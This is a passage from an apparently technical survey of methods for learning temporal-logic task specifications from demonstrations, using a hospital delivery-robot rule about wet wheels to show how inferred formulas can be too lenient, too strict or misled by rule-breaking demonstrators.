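An "until" is true immediately if its second part already holds, so an agent that starts at red satisfies this formula without visiting green or blue. When the agent starts away from all three regions, the formula requires all three visits, in the right order unless one immediately follows another. The demonstrations could not reveal the problem with starting at red because they all follow the true rule, and a formula that is too lenient accepts them too. Only an episode in which a trained policy started at red and skipped a later visit could have revealed it. The inferred distances for red and blue are also slightly larger than the true ones, so an agent that stops just short of either region can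 count as having visited it.

The researchers also taught a real robot arm to insert pegs into holes tilted by −25°, 60° and 90°, after demonstrations with tilts of at most 10°. Each hole took about four hours of further training.

### Inferring a specification without a reward

Some methods need no reward. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, compare the demonstrators with an agent that acts at random. If a share p of the demonstrations satisfies a formula and random actions satisfy it with probability q, the formula's score per demonstration is

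p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

provided that p is at least q. A formula scores well if the demonstrators satisfy it far more often than chance would.

The researchers' test rule, which closely resembles the ward rule, requires a robot that has stepped in water to visit a drying tile before it recharges. Given five demonstrations, the search found exactly this rule among 930 candidate formulas in about 95 seconds. The robot already had rules to recharge and avoid lava, and the researchers combined the new rule with these using a logical "and".

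The score can favor a rule that is stricter than the intended one. Suppose the porters in the delivery robot example always take the long route, and a random agent picks either route with equal probability. Random actions then satisfy the ward rule 90% of the time and "never use the short corridor" 50% of the time. The scores are 0.11 and 0.69, so the method chooses the corridor rule. Demonstrations in which porters use the corridor with dry wheels, or stop at the mat on the way, would correct this.

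Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, use genetic search to find a formula, trading off its fit to the demonstrations against its length. They measure a violation by the number of steps that must be deleted from an episode to make the formula true. In one test, an agent keeps trying to reach a good state but succeeds only 1% of the time. When the search scored formulas on the states the agent reached, 18 of 20 runs returned "always false", but when it scored them on the actions the agent chose, all 20 found the right formula, "always good". The choice between states and actions matters for any rule that demonstrators try to follow but sometimes cannot.

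In their other test, a cleaning robot had to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. The search never returned the true rule, because "always room clean" is shorter and produces the same behaviour. Kasenberg and Scheutz say the shorter formula is arguably the better description. That is reasonable in the room where they recorded the robot, but the two formulas could produce different behaviour elsewhere. A search took about nine hours for an environment with 77 states.

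Later methods infer the automaton directly. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) identifies it from one or two demonstrations. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2026) builds it by merging states that look alike. Merging makes the automaton accept sequences that nobody demonstrated, so the method enforces the known safety rules throughout the process, and the learned automaton never contained unsafe behaviour. A hospital could supply its written rules as the known safety rules and infer only the unwritten ones.

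### When the demonstrators break the rule

Suppose the porters break the ward rule in 5% of their deliveries. Scobee and Sastry's method and inverse logic-constraint learning both discard any rule that a demonstration violates. With 20 demonstrations, the chance that at least one breaks the rule is 64%. With 100 it is 99.4%, so the search will almost certainly reject the true rule and return a weaker one.

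Someone could first remove the episodes that break the rule. This requires people who can recognise a violation, which is easier than stating the rule. Filtering also hides how often the porters took the risk. If they took the short route on 25 of 100 trips and broke the rule on five of those, the remaining 95 trips include 20 on the short route, all of which look safe.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' score tolerates violations, but for the ward rule it falls from 0.11 to 0.017 per demonstration when 5% of the demonstrations break the rule. If half the deliveries are at night, all five violations happened then, and the vocabulary has no label for the corridor, then "No wet wheels in the ward, except at night" fits every demonstration and scores 0.051, three times as much as the true rule. All five violations would fall at night by chance about once in 32 times, so a vocabulary with 30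 such conditions will contain at least one misleading exception about 61% of the time.

The exception might also be real, since night staff may tacitly accept wet wheels while patients are asleep. The data look the same in both cases, but a readable formula at least lets the designer ask the porters whether the exception is real.

*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) instead assumes that the expert keeps an expected cost below a threshold. It therefore treats porters who break the ward rule by mistake in 5% of deliveries as if they had a budget of 0.05. An expert may intend such a budget for power consumption, but for the ward rule, this assumption treats mistakes as permitted.

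### Formulas that fit the sample

An inferred formula may agree with every demonstration and still be wrong. Hand-written traces can catch such mistakes, as they do in a monitor, but the designer has to know which traces to try. Software can search for them instead. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, keep every formula up to a certain size that fits the labelled traces. Their program picks two of these formulas and finds a trace on which they disagree. It then asks a person whether the trace is acceptable, and either answer eliminates at least one formula.

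A porter who knows no logic could settle the choice between "until" and "weak until" for the ward rule by telling the program whether an episode may end right after a spill.

In tests on 36 formulas, the program identified every target when it compared all the rivals, even with as many as 5.1 million candidates. After ten initial traces, it needed an average of 6.2 more questions when it could use any trace, and 2.5 when it could use only traces possible in a given environment. A simulated teacher answered every question correctly. A mistaken answer from a real porter would permanently eliminate the correct formula.

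Questions restricted to possible traces cannot distinguish formulas that differ only on impossible ones, and a trace that is impossible in one hospital may be common in another. If the mat lies across the only door to the ward, "use the mat after a spill" and "use the mat before every entry" give the same result on every trip that ends in the ward. In a hospital with the mat in a side corridor, the two rules would give different results on some trips.

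Roy and Huang also test the final formula on fresh random traces. If the teacher agrees with it on all 300 traces, its error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. This bound is less reassuring for a rule that seldom applies. If only one trace in 200 contains a spill, a formula that is wrong on every trace with a spill can still have an error rate of only 0.5%.

### Labels missing from the vocabulary

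A search for a formula can only combine the labels in its vocabulary. Suppose the porters use the short corridor and turn back to the mat whenever they hit a spill, and the vocabulary includes "mat" and "ward" but not "spill". Going straight to the ward then produces the same trace whether the wheels are wet or dry. The porters go straight there with dry wheels, so any formula that rejects doing so with wet wheels also rejects a demonstration.

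Cho and colleagues gave all the methods features related to the true rule, so their results do not show how the methods perform without such features. If a policy satisfies the inferred formula and earns clearly more reward than the demonstrators did, the formula probably leaves out something that held the demonstrators back.

A rule that replaces the true condition with a correlated one is harder to spot. If cleaners mop in the mornings, most spills occur then, and the search may return "do not enter the ward from the short corridor in the morning". The formula fits the sample, but a porter who reads it will ask why the time of day matters. A test trace with a dry floor at 9 a.m. shows whether the restriction depends on the time or the spill.

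Other methods learn the labels too. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) finds subgoals by clustering the demonstrations. This suits the steps of a task better than its prohibitions, because a place that everyone avoids forms no cluster. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) describes a system that learns the labels and the automaton together from raw observations such as images. Those labels have no names, so someone has to work out what each one detects before a porter can check the rule.
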